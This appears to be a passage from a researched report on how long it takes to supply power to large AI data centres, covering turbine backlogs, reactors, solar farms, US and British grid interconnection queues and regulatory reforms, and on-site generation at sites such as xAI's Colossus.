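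The industry had a similar boom in the first half of the 2000s, when American developers built some 200 gigawatts of gas plants, expecting to profit from newly deregulated electricity markets. Wholesale power prices fell, the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and developers cancelled many turbine orders. Manufacturers that had expanded for the boom had too little work for years afterward. Demand slumped again in the 2010s, and in December 2017 General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division.

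A turbine factory needs decades of orders to pay for itself, so its owner loses money if a boom lasts only five years. Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, told investors that the company was not immediately seeking twice as many orders. GE Vernova is adding machines inside its existing factories and paying for them with customers' down payments, which puts much of the risk on the customers. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July that he needed more time to say when customers would sign for 2032. Moses Sutton, a BNP Paribas analyst, took this as a possible sign that growth was peaking and told investors that "the jury's out" on GE Vernova's expansion to 30 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported.

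A government could remove some of this caution by promising to buy the turbines whatever happened to demand, but some delay would remain. Cavada said the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, so the few foundries able to cast turbine blades that survive temperatures above the melting point of their own metal would also have to expand.

### Waiting for a turbine and making one

Most of the five-year wait for a turbine is spent in the queue while the factory builds other customers' machines. A buyer with priority, whether it paid for an earlier place or a government ordered the maker to serve it first, waits only while the factory builds its turbine.

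Cavada's two years just after the pandemic is a reasonable upper estimate of that time, since the queue was short then but probably not empty. GE Vernova's wind business has weak orders, so it shows how quickly a manufacturer can deliver without a queue. In November 2026 it announced an order for three wind turbines in Germany, with delivery due to begin in August 2027 and the wind farm to start up that December. A large gas turbine is much harder to make than a wind turbine, so the comparison shows only how much a queue can add.

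A buyer who could take over another customer's nearly finished turbine would wait even less. GE Vernova shipped 13 heavy-duty gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, or one a week, and a plant like Three Rivers needs two. The turbines would have to match the local grid's frequency, because large models for America's 60-hertz system don't work on the 50-hertz systems of Europe and most of Asia. The original buyer, most likely a utility, would lose the capacity it was counting on.

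Priority for turbines roughly halves the time it takes to get power. Suppose a plant takes three years to build and needs its turbines halfway through, and the developer gets permits and starts construction while waiting for them. An ordinary buyer who joined GE Vernova's queue at the end of 2026 would receive turbines around the end of 2031 and have power in mid-2033, six and a half years after joining. A buyer with priority who waited two years for turbines would have power in mid-2030. A buyer given turbines taken from another customer would have power around the end of 2029, because construction time would then be the limit.

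Buyers can already get some priority just by paying more. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at Siemens Energy, said that customers, especially data centre companies, would pay a premium for faster delivery, and that speed was currently "more critical than efficiency". Some data centre builders use small turbines and engines instead of large turbines, because they are easier to get, though less efficient.

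### New reactors

A new nuclear plant takes far longer to build than a gas plant, even if the developer can get all the equipment on time. The most recent American example is the pair of reactors that Georgia Power and its partners added to the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each with a capacity of a little over 1.1 gigawatts. Southern Nuclear, Georgia Power's sister company, applied for a site permit in 2006. Regulators issued the construction and operating licences in February 2012, and workers poured the first reactor's foundation in 2013. That reactor began commercial operation in July 2023 and the second in April 2024, about seven years later than planned and at more than double the original budget. The first reactor took 17 years from permit application to commercial operation, including ten years of construction.

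Vogtle was an unusually slow project. Its builders were the first in the United States to use the design, the industry had lost much of its experience since the last wave of construction, and Westinghouse, the designer, went bankrupt in 2017. China builds reactors continuously, with crews who move from one to the next, and finishes them much faster. The first reactor at Zhangzhou, on China's south-east coast, took a little over five years from the first concrete in October 2019 to commercial operation in January 2025. That is still longer than the wait for a gas turbine in most of the scenarios above, and it excludes approvals and site preparation.

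Developers hope that small modular reactors, which use factory-made parts and produce a few hundred megawatts, will be faster to build. GE Vernova is supplying the first reactor of its design to Ontario Power Generation, which received a construction licence in April 2025 and aimed to have the 300-megawatt unit running by the end of 2030. If it meets that date, the reactor will have taken nearly six years from the licence and will supply less than a third of the power a one-gigawatt data centre needs. Later units should be quicker, but there is no track record yet to show by how much.

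### Restarted reactors

Reopening a closed reactor avoids most of the construction, because the containment building, turbine hall and grid connection are still there. The owner must still inspect and repair the plant, buy fuel, train operators and persuade the regulator to reinstate the old licence.

Japan has restarted several reactors. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa 2 shut down during the March 2011 earthquake. The company applied for a safety review in December 2013, won approval in February 2020 and restarted the reactor in October 2024, after building a much higher sea wall. The eleven years from application to restart reflect the rules Japan adopted after the Fukushima accident more than the engineering.

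A plant that closed for commercial reasons should be quicker to reopen. The Palisades reactor in Michigan, for example, shut down in May 2022, and Holtec, which had bought it to dismantle it, soon decided to reopen it instead. American regulators had never handled such a request. They restored the plant's operating status in August 2025, after Holtec had found extensive wear in the steam generators, and Holtec then missed its target of restarting by the end of that year. By then, the effort to restore about 800 megawatts had taken more than three years, roughly as long as building a gas plant that already has its turbines.

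Constellation plans a similar restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where Microsoft has agreed to buy the power, and NextEra plans one at Duane Arnold in Iowa for Google. The three American plants together would supply about 2.2 gigawatts, not much more than OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. Few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart, so restarts can supply one or two buyers but not a national programme.

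### Solar farms with batteries

Solar farms use the simplest equipment and take the least time to build. Crews drive posts into the ground, bolt panels to them and connect the wiring. They can work on many fields at once, so a project five times the size need not take much longer if the developer can find enough workers. Chinese factories can make far more panels than the world installs, so developers don't have to queue for them as they do for gas turbines.

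The Gemini project in the Nevada desert combines 690 megawatts of solar panels with batteries that can store about 1,400 megawatt-hours. The federal government began its environmental review in 2018 and approved the project in May 2020. Construction started in 2022, after the developer had arranged financing, and the whole project was running by July 2024. The process took about six years, of which about two were construction.

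A solar farm delivers far less than its rated capacity because the sun is down for much of the day. If Gemini's panels average 30% of their maximum, they supply a mean of about 200 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about five times as many panels. It would also need 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage, ten times the capacity of Gemini's batteries, to run through 14 hours without sun, and another source of power for cloudy weeks.

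Five plants the size of Gemini would cover around 100 square kilometres. In the United States, finding that much land and getting approval to use it could easily take longer than building on it. A government that owned empty desert and could waive the review would avoid most of those four years. That would leave about two years for construction, less than for any gas plant or reactor built from bare ground.

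## How long it takes to connect to the grid

A solar farm with batteries takes about two years to build, but it can't sell power to the public until a grid operator connects it. In the United States, getting that connection usually takes longer than building the farm. A data centre that buys power from the grid also needs a connection, so an actor who builds a plant to supply a data centre elsewhere may have to wait for two connections.

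Regional organisations operate the high-voltage grid in much of the United States. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers 13 states between Illinois and the Atlantic coast. In most of the South-East and West, utilities operate their own lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most of these operators, but it has little authority over the grid that covers most of Texas, which has few links to neighbouring grids.

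### From request to operation

A developer first sends the grid operator a request stating the plant's type, size and location. The request joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the operator to study and approve their connection. Federal rules also require a deposit and proof that the developer controls at least 90% of the land it needs.

Engineers then use a computer model of the grid to check whether the plant would overload any line, whether circuit breakers could still interrupt a short circuit, and whether the voltage would stay steady if something nearby failed. If the grid needs new equipment, they design and price it in a further study. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) covers the first group of projects to go through its new three-round process. The main studies in the three rounds took an average of 120,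 183 and 152 days, about 15 months in total. Of the 306 projects that entered the first round, 130 reached the third.

The operator charges developers for the upgrades their plants make necessary, and the way it divides the bill affects how long everyone waits. Suppose a line has room for another 500 megawatts and four developers each want to connect a 200-megawatt plant. Under the older method, the operator studies requests in order of arrival. The first two plants fit. The third would overload the line, so its developer must pay for the whole upgrade, say $60 million. If that developer withdraws, the operator must redo its study of the fourth plant, whose developer now faces the $60 million bill. Under the newer method, the operator studies all four plants as a cluster and charges each developer $15 million. If one withdraws, the other three plants total 600 megawatts and still need the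 upgrade, so their developers pay $20 million each.

The studies lead to an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the terms of the connection and who pays for what. The utility then builds the upgrades and the developer builds the plant. The developer often needs more time before construction to get permits, financing and a buyer for the power.

Texas has a shorter procedure. Its operator, ERCOT, connects plants without first upgrading the wider network, and orders them to cut output when the lines are full. Since 2010, projects in Texas have taken an average of about 23 months to get from request to agreement, compared with 35 or 36 months elsewhere. The US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee says that Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country, and has described a bill that would make other operators offer a similar service. In return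 for the faster connection, developers accept the risk that a plant behind a crowded line may have to sit idle when power is most valuable.

### The typical wait, and the projects it leaves out

The best figures on waiting times come from *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that compiles records from 56 grid operators and utilities covering about 97% of American generating capacity. The typical plant that opened in 2024 had taken 55 months from its connection request to commercial operation. The median time from signed connection agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 11 for plants that opened in 2007, which means much of the wait now comes after the grid-impact studies are finished.

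In the lab's next edition, which the American Public Power Association summarised in July 2026, the median for 2025 was above five years. Reaching an agreement alone took well over three years. Interconnection.fyi, which collects the lab's data, put the 2025 median at 5.5 years in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) and found that it fell to 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026. Advanced Energy United, a trade association for clean energy companies, gives 60 months for 2025 in *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026).

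| Year the plant opened | Median time from request to operation |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 20 months (Advanced Energy United) |
| 2008 | 22 months (Rand and colleagues) |
| 2015 | 36 months (Rand and colleagues) |
| 2024 | 55 months (Rand and colleagues) |
| 2025 | 60 months (Advanced Energy United) or 66 (Interconnection.fyi) |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months (Interconnection.fyi) |

These medians come from incomplete records. Rand and colleagues had opening dates for only 72% of operating plants. Of the 264 plants in their 2024 sample, 144 were in Texas, and none were in New York, New England or most of the Midwest. Since Texas connects plants faster than other regions, the true national median for 2024 was probably longer than 55 months. The figure for early 2026 covers only six months, so a few extra openings in a fast region could explain part of the improvement.

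The medians also cover only projects that reached operation. Of all the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024. Developers had withdrawn 77%, and the rest was still waiting. Developers also later abandoned 36% of the connection agreements they signed between 2000 and 2021. A forecaster who assumes that every project in the queue will open after about five years would greatly overestimate how much new power will come online.

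These statistics probably understate the prospects of a single determined builder, though. Many requests are speculative, and developers have often filed several for the same project to find the cheapest place to connect, then dropped the others. Gas projects fared better than average, with 30% of requests ending in an operating plant. The typical wait also includes delays that have little to do with the grid. Californian solar farms built since 2018 typically took more than four years to open after signing an agreement, largely because of trouble with contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines. An actor with money, land and its own use for the power would avoid some of these delays, but would still have to wait for the studies and upgrades.

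The queue has been shrinking since it peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. By Interconnection.fyi's count, it fell from 2,273 to 1,971 gigawatts during 2025, as developers withdrew 733 gigawatts and added 481, and plants totalling 50 gigawatts started up. Those plants made up only about 6% of the capacity that left the queue.

Higher deposits and land requirements led developers to withdraw weak projects, and large clusters in the Midwest and the Great Plains reached stages where developers had to commit more money or leave the queue. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* also cites the 2025 tax law, which cut support for wind and solar. Some of the decline was administrative. In May 2026 PJM removed 353 old requests, totalling 43 gigawatts, whose developers had not reapplied under its new procedure.

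The queue was down to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June. In August, as PJM's new cycle of applications arrived, the national queue grew by 219 gigawatts in a single reporting period, according to Interconnection.fyi. This increase probably took the queue back above its level at the start of the year. Gas plants made up 103 gigawatts of the new requests.

### Connecting a data centre

A data centre is a large load, meaning a single very large user of electricity. Its developer normally applies to the local utility. The utility's engineers check whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra demand, and the two sides sign a contract for service. The regional operator has to make sure that the wider network can deliver the power and that there are enough plants to generate it.

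PJM has no interconnection queue for large loads. Instead, utilities report the data centres they expect as adjustments to PJM's long-term demand forecast, which it uses to plan the grid (PJM, 2026). Twelve utilities presented their proposals in September 2026. PJM required them to ask customers whether they had made the same request elsewhere, because a developer looking for the fastest connection can apply in several places, and the same data centre can then be counted more than once.

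Berkeley Lab's statistics leave out data centres, so there is no comparable national median for them. PJM says its studies of large loads take about two years under current procedures. The studies are only part of the wait where the grid is already full. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned developers of the largest sites that they might wait up to seven years for power.

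A data centre also needs enough generation to supply it, so a grid operator may have room on its lines and still be unable to promise it power. FERC notes that PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. New power plants help to meet that demand, but every new data centre makes the shortage worse.

Large loads can also disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly. On 22 July 2026, a routine fault on a PJM line prompted data centres using nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators simultaneously, according to PJM (2026). Operators must keep supply and demand equal at every moment, so suddenly losing as much demand as a large city uses can be as dangerous as losing several power stations. PJM managed the event safely but has since proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through small disturbances.

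The law also treats the two kinds of connection differently. FERC has long regulated how plants connect to the high-voltage grid, while states regulate retail customers, a category that traditionally included factories and data centres (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). A plant's developer can therefore rely on a fairly standard federal procedure, but the terms for a data centre vary by state and utility. Plant developers pay for most of the upgrades they cause, whereas utilities have often spread the cost of serving a large load across all their customers' bills.

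### New lines and transformers

A connection takes longest when it depends on a new high-voltage line. The line needs a continuous route across many people's land, so one landowner or county can hold up the whole project. In the United States, a line that crosses a state border usually needs approval from each state, and often from federal agencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can authorise an interstate gas pipeline by itself, but for power lines it has only a backup role, in corridors that the Energy Department has designated.

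The Cardinal–Hickory Creek line, which runs 102 miles between Dubuque County in Iowa and the outskirts of Madison, Wisconsin, took more than nine years to get from its first approval to construction. The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, approved it in December 2011. Federal agencies began their environmental review in 2016. Wisconsin's regulators approved the line in September 2019 and Iowa's in May 2020, and construction began in 2021.

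Conservation groups sued over the stretch of just over a mile where the line crosses a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. A federal judge ruled against the crossing in January 2022, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in July 2023. The owners then arranged to swap land with the refuge. The judge blocked the swap in March 2024, and the appeals court lifted that order in May. The whole line opened in September 2024, almost 13 years after MISO approved it. Construction took about three of those years, including the interruptions.

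The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires the federal review. Before a federal agency approves a project that could significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed study of the likely effects and the alternatives. The Act does not forbid harmful projects. It is enforced largely through lawsuits, in which a judge who finds the study inadequate can order the agency to redo it, so agencies write long studies to protect themselves. Studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years.

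Successive governments have tried to shorten the process. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and a 150-page limit for most full studies. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures aimed at finishing some energy reviews in about 28 days, though not those for wind or solar. A month later the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' decisions about what to study. These changes could save a line like Cardinal–Hickory Creek a few years, but they bind only federal agencies and courts, so state reviews would still have taken as long.

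Most connections don't need a line of this kind. A short link to a nearby substation may be enough, and a utility can often avoid a new route by replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current. These smaller jobs still require equipment that is hard to get.

Transformers are the main example of grid equipment with long lead times. They raise the voltage of a plant's output so that power can travel a long way with small losses, then lower it again for the user. The largest weigh several hundred tons. Manufacturers build each one to order, wind much of the copper by hand and use a special steel that only one company makes in the United States. Energy Central, a trade news service, put lead times for transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers at two to three years in 2026. Buyers waited about a year in 2021.

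If a developer ordered a transformer when it signed its connection agreement, a three-year delivery time would account for the entire 35-month median between agreement and operation. A developer can order earlier, but it risks paying for equipment it can't use if the connection studies go badly. Large companies can take that risk more easily because they can move a transformer to another of their sites if the voltages match. As with gas turbines, most of the delay falls on companies that join the queue late and have neither spare equipment nor a claim on someone else's order.

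### Attempts to shorten the wait

FERC's main reform for power plants is Order 2023, issued in July 2023. It requires grid operators to study projects in clusters and give priority to those that are ready. It also raised deposits, required developers to secure land and set penalties for operators that finish studies late. In June 2026, Advanced Energy United found that most regions were making notable progress with their backlogs, but there was no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

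The fall in the median to 4.8 years is weak evidence that the order works, because the typical plant that opened in early 2026 had applied in 2021, two years before FERC issued the order. A better early sign is that developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024. Weak projects are leaving sooner, which should spare the others some repeated studies. The effect on finished plants will take several more years to appear.

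Some operators have also created fast tracks. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026) describes one under which PJM can consider up to ten requests a year for large plants or large expansions. If each request were for a 1,250-megawatt gas plant, the track could handle 12.5 gigawatts a year. That could add significantly to supply, though the plants would still need turbines.

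On 23 October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts, such as large data centres. Under the proposal, as FERC describes it, data centres that agree to cut their power use when the grid is under strain might have their connection studies finished faster, perhaps within 60 days. Large loads might also have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

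On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority, which serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand, instead of writing one national rule. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) gave one of them, PJM, 60 days to justify its existing rules or explain how it would change them. FERC proposed to define a large load as a new customer using at least 50 megawatts. Wilson and Li say that separate orders are harder for states to challenge in court than a general rule. They also say the orders call for studies that take 60 to 90 days, temporary service while the utility builds upgrades, and payments from large loads towards the cost of those upgrades. They expect little immediate effect on data centres.

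The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, was the furthest ahead. It already had a special study process for large loads, and in June FERC approved a service that connects them quickly if SPP can cut their supply when the grid is tight (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). This suits a data centre that can pause some of its work or run on batteries for a few hours. MISO planned to study large loads and the plants meant to serve them together instead of in sequence, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

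PJM, where most of the pressure is, took longer. In July it asked for more time to consult its members, and in August FERC (2026) extended the deadline by 90 days, to 16 November. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have let PJM cut off large loads that didn't bring matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

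Five regional operators had submitted reforms by 19 November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Under its plan, Fast Energization, PJM would study new plants and large loads together and cut the time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Applicants would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build. PJM asked for a ruling within 120 days, so FERC might decide by the middle of March 2027, almost 17 months after Wright's directive.

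Some of the customers the plan is meant to help doubt that it will work. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that combining the studies could complicate the process and lengthen delays, according to Isabel Miller (2026), in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*. John Miller (2026), writing for an association of large energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, predicts that the plan will slow connections for both plants and customers. They have a point, because a data centre that withdraws from a joint study could change the results for every power plant in the same group. PJM argues that it already has to work out the combined effect of plants and loads, and that separate studies duplicate effort.

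Even if the studies take only a year, the utility must still build the upgrades. PJM describes study time as the part of the problem that its planners can influence. Approved reforms can also take years to start. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to create new services for data centres built beside power plants, and PJM proposed to start offering them in June 2029. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date. Delays like these help explain why many developers now bring their own generators.

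### Britain's reordered queue

Britain, which has a single, publicly owned operator for its high-voltage system, the National Energy System Operator, had a more extreme version of the same problem. Operators had offered connections in order of application, with few checks on whether a project was ready. By early 2025 the queue held more than 700 gigawatts, several times what the country expected to need by 2030, and some developers had connection dates 15 years away.

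Order 2023 favours American projects that are ready. Britain's reform also requires a project to fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs, and where. The energy regulator, Ofgem, approved it in April 2025. In December the grid operator announced a new list of 283 gigawatts of generation and storage, with about half due to connect by 2030 and the rest by 2035. It had removed or postponed most of the old queue in about eight months. An American operator would find it much harder to reorder its queue this way, because FERC's rules require it to treat different kinds of plant alike unless it can justify the difference.

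A government that can reorder a queue in eight months could put its own data centres at the front. But reordering the queue doesn't add power lines, and Britain builds those about as slowly as the United States. The developers of the Beauly–Denny line, which carries wind power south through the Scottish Highlands, applied for permission in September 2005. Ministers approved it in January 2010, after a long public inquiry, and the line opened at the end of 2015. Being first in Britain's queue therefore helps most at sites where the existing grid still has room.

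## How data centres get power without waiting for the grid

An American power plant typically waits about five years for its grid connection, and a large data centre can wait longer. Yet the largest AI data centres have gone from bare land to operation in two years or less. The difference comes partly from how analysts count the time, and partly from builders who open before the grid is ready to supply them or request less power from it.

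### How Epoch AI dates construction

Epoch AI estimates build times from satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work, or from local permits. It counts a site as operational once documents show a live electrical load or images show a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time for crews to fit out the interior and install and connect the racks of chips. It then estimates when the whole campus can draw 1 GW.

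Epoch AI (2025) announced in November that gigawatt-scale data centres could take two years or less to build. GlobeSt, a property news service, reported build times ranging from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The sample was small, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted only 13 American sites at the time.

The 1 GW dates are approximate. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A cooling unit can remove twice or half as much heat as Epoch AI's model assumes, depending on its fan speed. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80% of the estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site estimated at 1 GW really had 0.7 GW and was adding 100 megawatts a month, Epoch AI would have dated the milestone three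 months too early.

Some of the dates were also forecasts. GlobeSt reported that in 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to exceed 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site's computing equipment could draw 676 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, for a total of about 1,010 megawatts at most, so Prometheus has apparently fallen behind that forecast.

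Epoch AI starts counting at the first land clearing, which leaves out the time a developer spends preparing. Going from buying land to finishing a data centre can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A developer can apply for a grid connection before clearing land, so much of the wait may be over when Epoch AI starts counting. Epoch AI also leaves out projects that have not broken ground, including any still waiting for a connection.

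Some very large sites can rely on the grid alone, partly because of early preparation. The Wisconsin and Michigan sites in Stargate, the $500 billion data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, are to run on grid power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that both will be complete about three years after construction began.

### Generators beside the data centre

A developer without a grid connection can build a power plant on site. *Bypassing the Grid*, by Thomas, whose firm Cleanview sells data on power projects, identified 59 American data centres that plan to do so. Only one of the projects he reviewed would use the large turbines that utilities buy, whose makers have sold most of their output for years ahead. The others chose smaller machines, many from manufacturers that had never served data centres.

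Thomas gives enough dates to show how quickly these machines arrive:

| Equipment | Example | Time from order |
|---|---|---|
| Small turbines based on aircraft engines | 10 from GE Vernova for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | About 13 months to completion |
| Gas piston engines | 2 GW from Caterpillar for a site in West Virginia | 8 to 19 months to delivery (planned) |
| Turbines from a new manufacturer | 1.21 GW from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer | At least 13 months to first delivery (planned) |
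| Fuel cells | 328 megawatts from Bloom Energy for the cloud company Nebius | 7 months or less to first operation (planned) |

GE Vernova makes a 35-megawatt turbine on a trailer, which it says it can install in 14 days. A large turbine takes one to two years to install.

Small generators burn more gas for each unit of electricity, but developers accept the extra fuel cost because delay would cost them more. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. The Boom turbines cost $1.25 billion, or about $1 million a megawatt, which is roughly five weeks of that revenue. Small generators also make breakdowns less disruptive, because a site with twenty 20-megawatt turbines can keep running if one fails, while a site with a single 400-megawatt turbine would lose all its power.

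The owner must then run a power plant, which few data centre companies know how to do. AI chips' power demand can jump or fall by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains the equipment. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports cracked turbines at small British projects and at xAI's Colossus site. In Virginia, the developer Vantage installed eight turbines because its utility could not connect it for many years. The plant failed in the summer of 2026, and the data centre ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours. Engineers can resume training from saved progress after an outage, but inference stops at once.

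Generators also need permits and fuel. Ohio has a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public hearing. In New Jersey, trouble getting an air permit has held up a 400-megawatt plant for Nebius, which is supposed to supply computing to Microsoft.

A gas pipeline can cause the same kind of delay as a power line. Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, was going to burn gas in turbines, but switched to fuel cells in April 2026 after trouble with air permits. The fuel cells also need gas, and in March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal regulators opened a full review of the route in May. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, more than three years after construction began, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027.

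### Fuel cells and batteries

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom's cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which makes air permits easier to obtain. They appear to cost more than turbines. Thomas suspects that a $2.65 billion purchase by the utility American Electric Power is for up to 900 megawatts of cells at a site in Wyoming. If so, the price is about $2.9 million a megawatt, nearly three times that of the Boom turbines. Supply is also limited. Bloom was making 1 GW of cells a year in mid-2026 and planned to double that by the end of the year, but Project Jupiter alone would take 2.45 GW.

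Batteries absorb the sudden swings in demand that damage turbines, and they can carry a site through short shortages. They don't generate power, so they can't replace a grid connection or a power plant. The batteries for Meta's data centre in Bowling Green, Ohio, can deliver 339 MW for two hours. Michigan's regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts in March 2026 to help a utility power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

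### Sites that already have power

A developer can also buy a factory or an older data centre and use its connection. The Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use the substation of an existing Foxconn plant. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and already had 319 megawatts when Meta converted it to AI use in early 2025.

But few old connections are big enough for a very large AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Lordstown to reach no more than 0.3 GW. Reusing one therefore suits a builder who wants a few hundred megawatts soon, or who needs somewhere to start while arranging more power.

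### Cutting demand and moving work

A utility must be able to serve all its customers in the few hours of the year when demand is highest. Suppose its lines can spare 700 megawatts in those hours and more than 1,000 the rest of the time. A 1,000-megawatt data centre would normally have to wait for an upgrade. If it agrees to cut its use by 30% when asked, it can connect to the existing lines.

Tests suggest that AI data centres can make cuts of this size. Utility Dive reports that demonstrations led by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, achieved cuts of up to 40%. In a British test, software from the company Emerald AI cut the load by more than a third in under a minute while protecting the most important work. The same software cut an Oregon data centre's power use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies. It slows or pauses training and other work that can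 wait.

Utilities and data centre owners disagree about who should control cuts to the data centres' power. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility, insists on being able to disconnect customers that want a faster connection. Owners fear that a sudden cut would damage their chips, and a utility in Oregon says its usual discounts are too small to make them give up profitable work. Owners would probably accept the utility's terms if the choice were between running 80% of a data centre now and all of it in five years.

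Emerald AI has also moved urgent work from a data centre short of power to another one halfway across the country. Inference is easy to spread over several sites because each request can go to whichever site has spare capacity. Training is harder to divide because the chips constantly exchange results, so developers keep them close together. An actor who already has a capable model could therefore run it using many modest grid connections instead of one enormous one.

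### xAI's Colossus

Thomas thinks xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis probably encouraged many other developers to try on-site power. xAI says it had heard that construction would take 24 months, but it finished the first phase in 122 days.

*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, notes that xAI's Colossus data centre occupies a former Electrolux factory of 750,000 square feet. xAI did not have to clear land, pour foundations or put up a roof, so its 122-day build is not comparable with Epoch AI's build times for bare land. The local grid would have needed years to supply enough power. From June 2024 xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas generators from VoltaGrid, and the first chips were running by early September.

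xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, then repeated the method on a much larger scale. Its Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre in the world, with enough power for 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. The data centre is in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that by July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was about 1,775 megawatts.

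Mississippi's regulators had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, arguing that its turbines amounted to an unlicensed power plant. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June and asked the judge to dismiss it, saying that a shutdown would threaten national security. The judge refused in October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she also rejected xAI's own request on 30 October. In her opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's air rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

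The lawsuit took more than six months to get past the requests for dismissal, during which xAI built one of the largest power plants in the state. A company that builds before the legal dispute is settled can therefore gain a good deal of time, even if it eventually loses in court.

The expansion also suggests that nobody can build a gigawatt of generating capacity in 122 days. By Thomas's count, xAI's two sites had about 1.5 GW of turbines in May 2026, nearly two years after the first trailers reached Memphis. At that average rate of 65 MW a month, a gigawatt takes about 15 months. Many companies could not do the same at once, either. GE Vernova has shipped a little over 350 of its trailer turbines worldwide, totalling about 12 GW, and seven sites the size of Southaven would need more turbines than that.

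Even the Nebius site in New Jersey, a much smaller copy of Colossus, took longer than planned. In March 2025 its builder, DataOne, aimed to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

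### How much capacity is on site, and how much arrives late

The 59 projects in Thomas's list would have about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned data centre capacity in the United States. By October 2026 Cleanview's count of on-site gas projects had risen to 110 GW, Latitude Media reports. Worldwide, projects with their own generation make up nearly half of announced capacity, according to a count by the energy intelligence firm Currence reported in Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. That count includes sites that combine their own generation with grid power.

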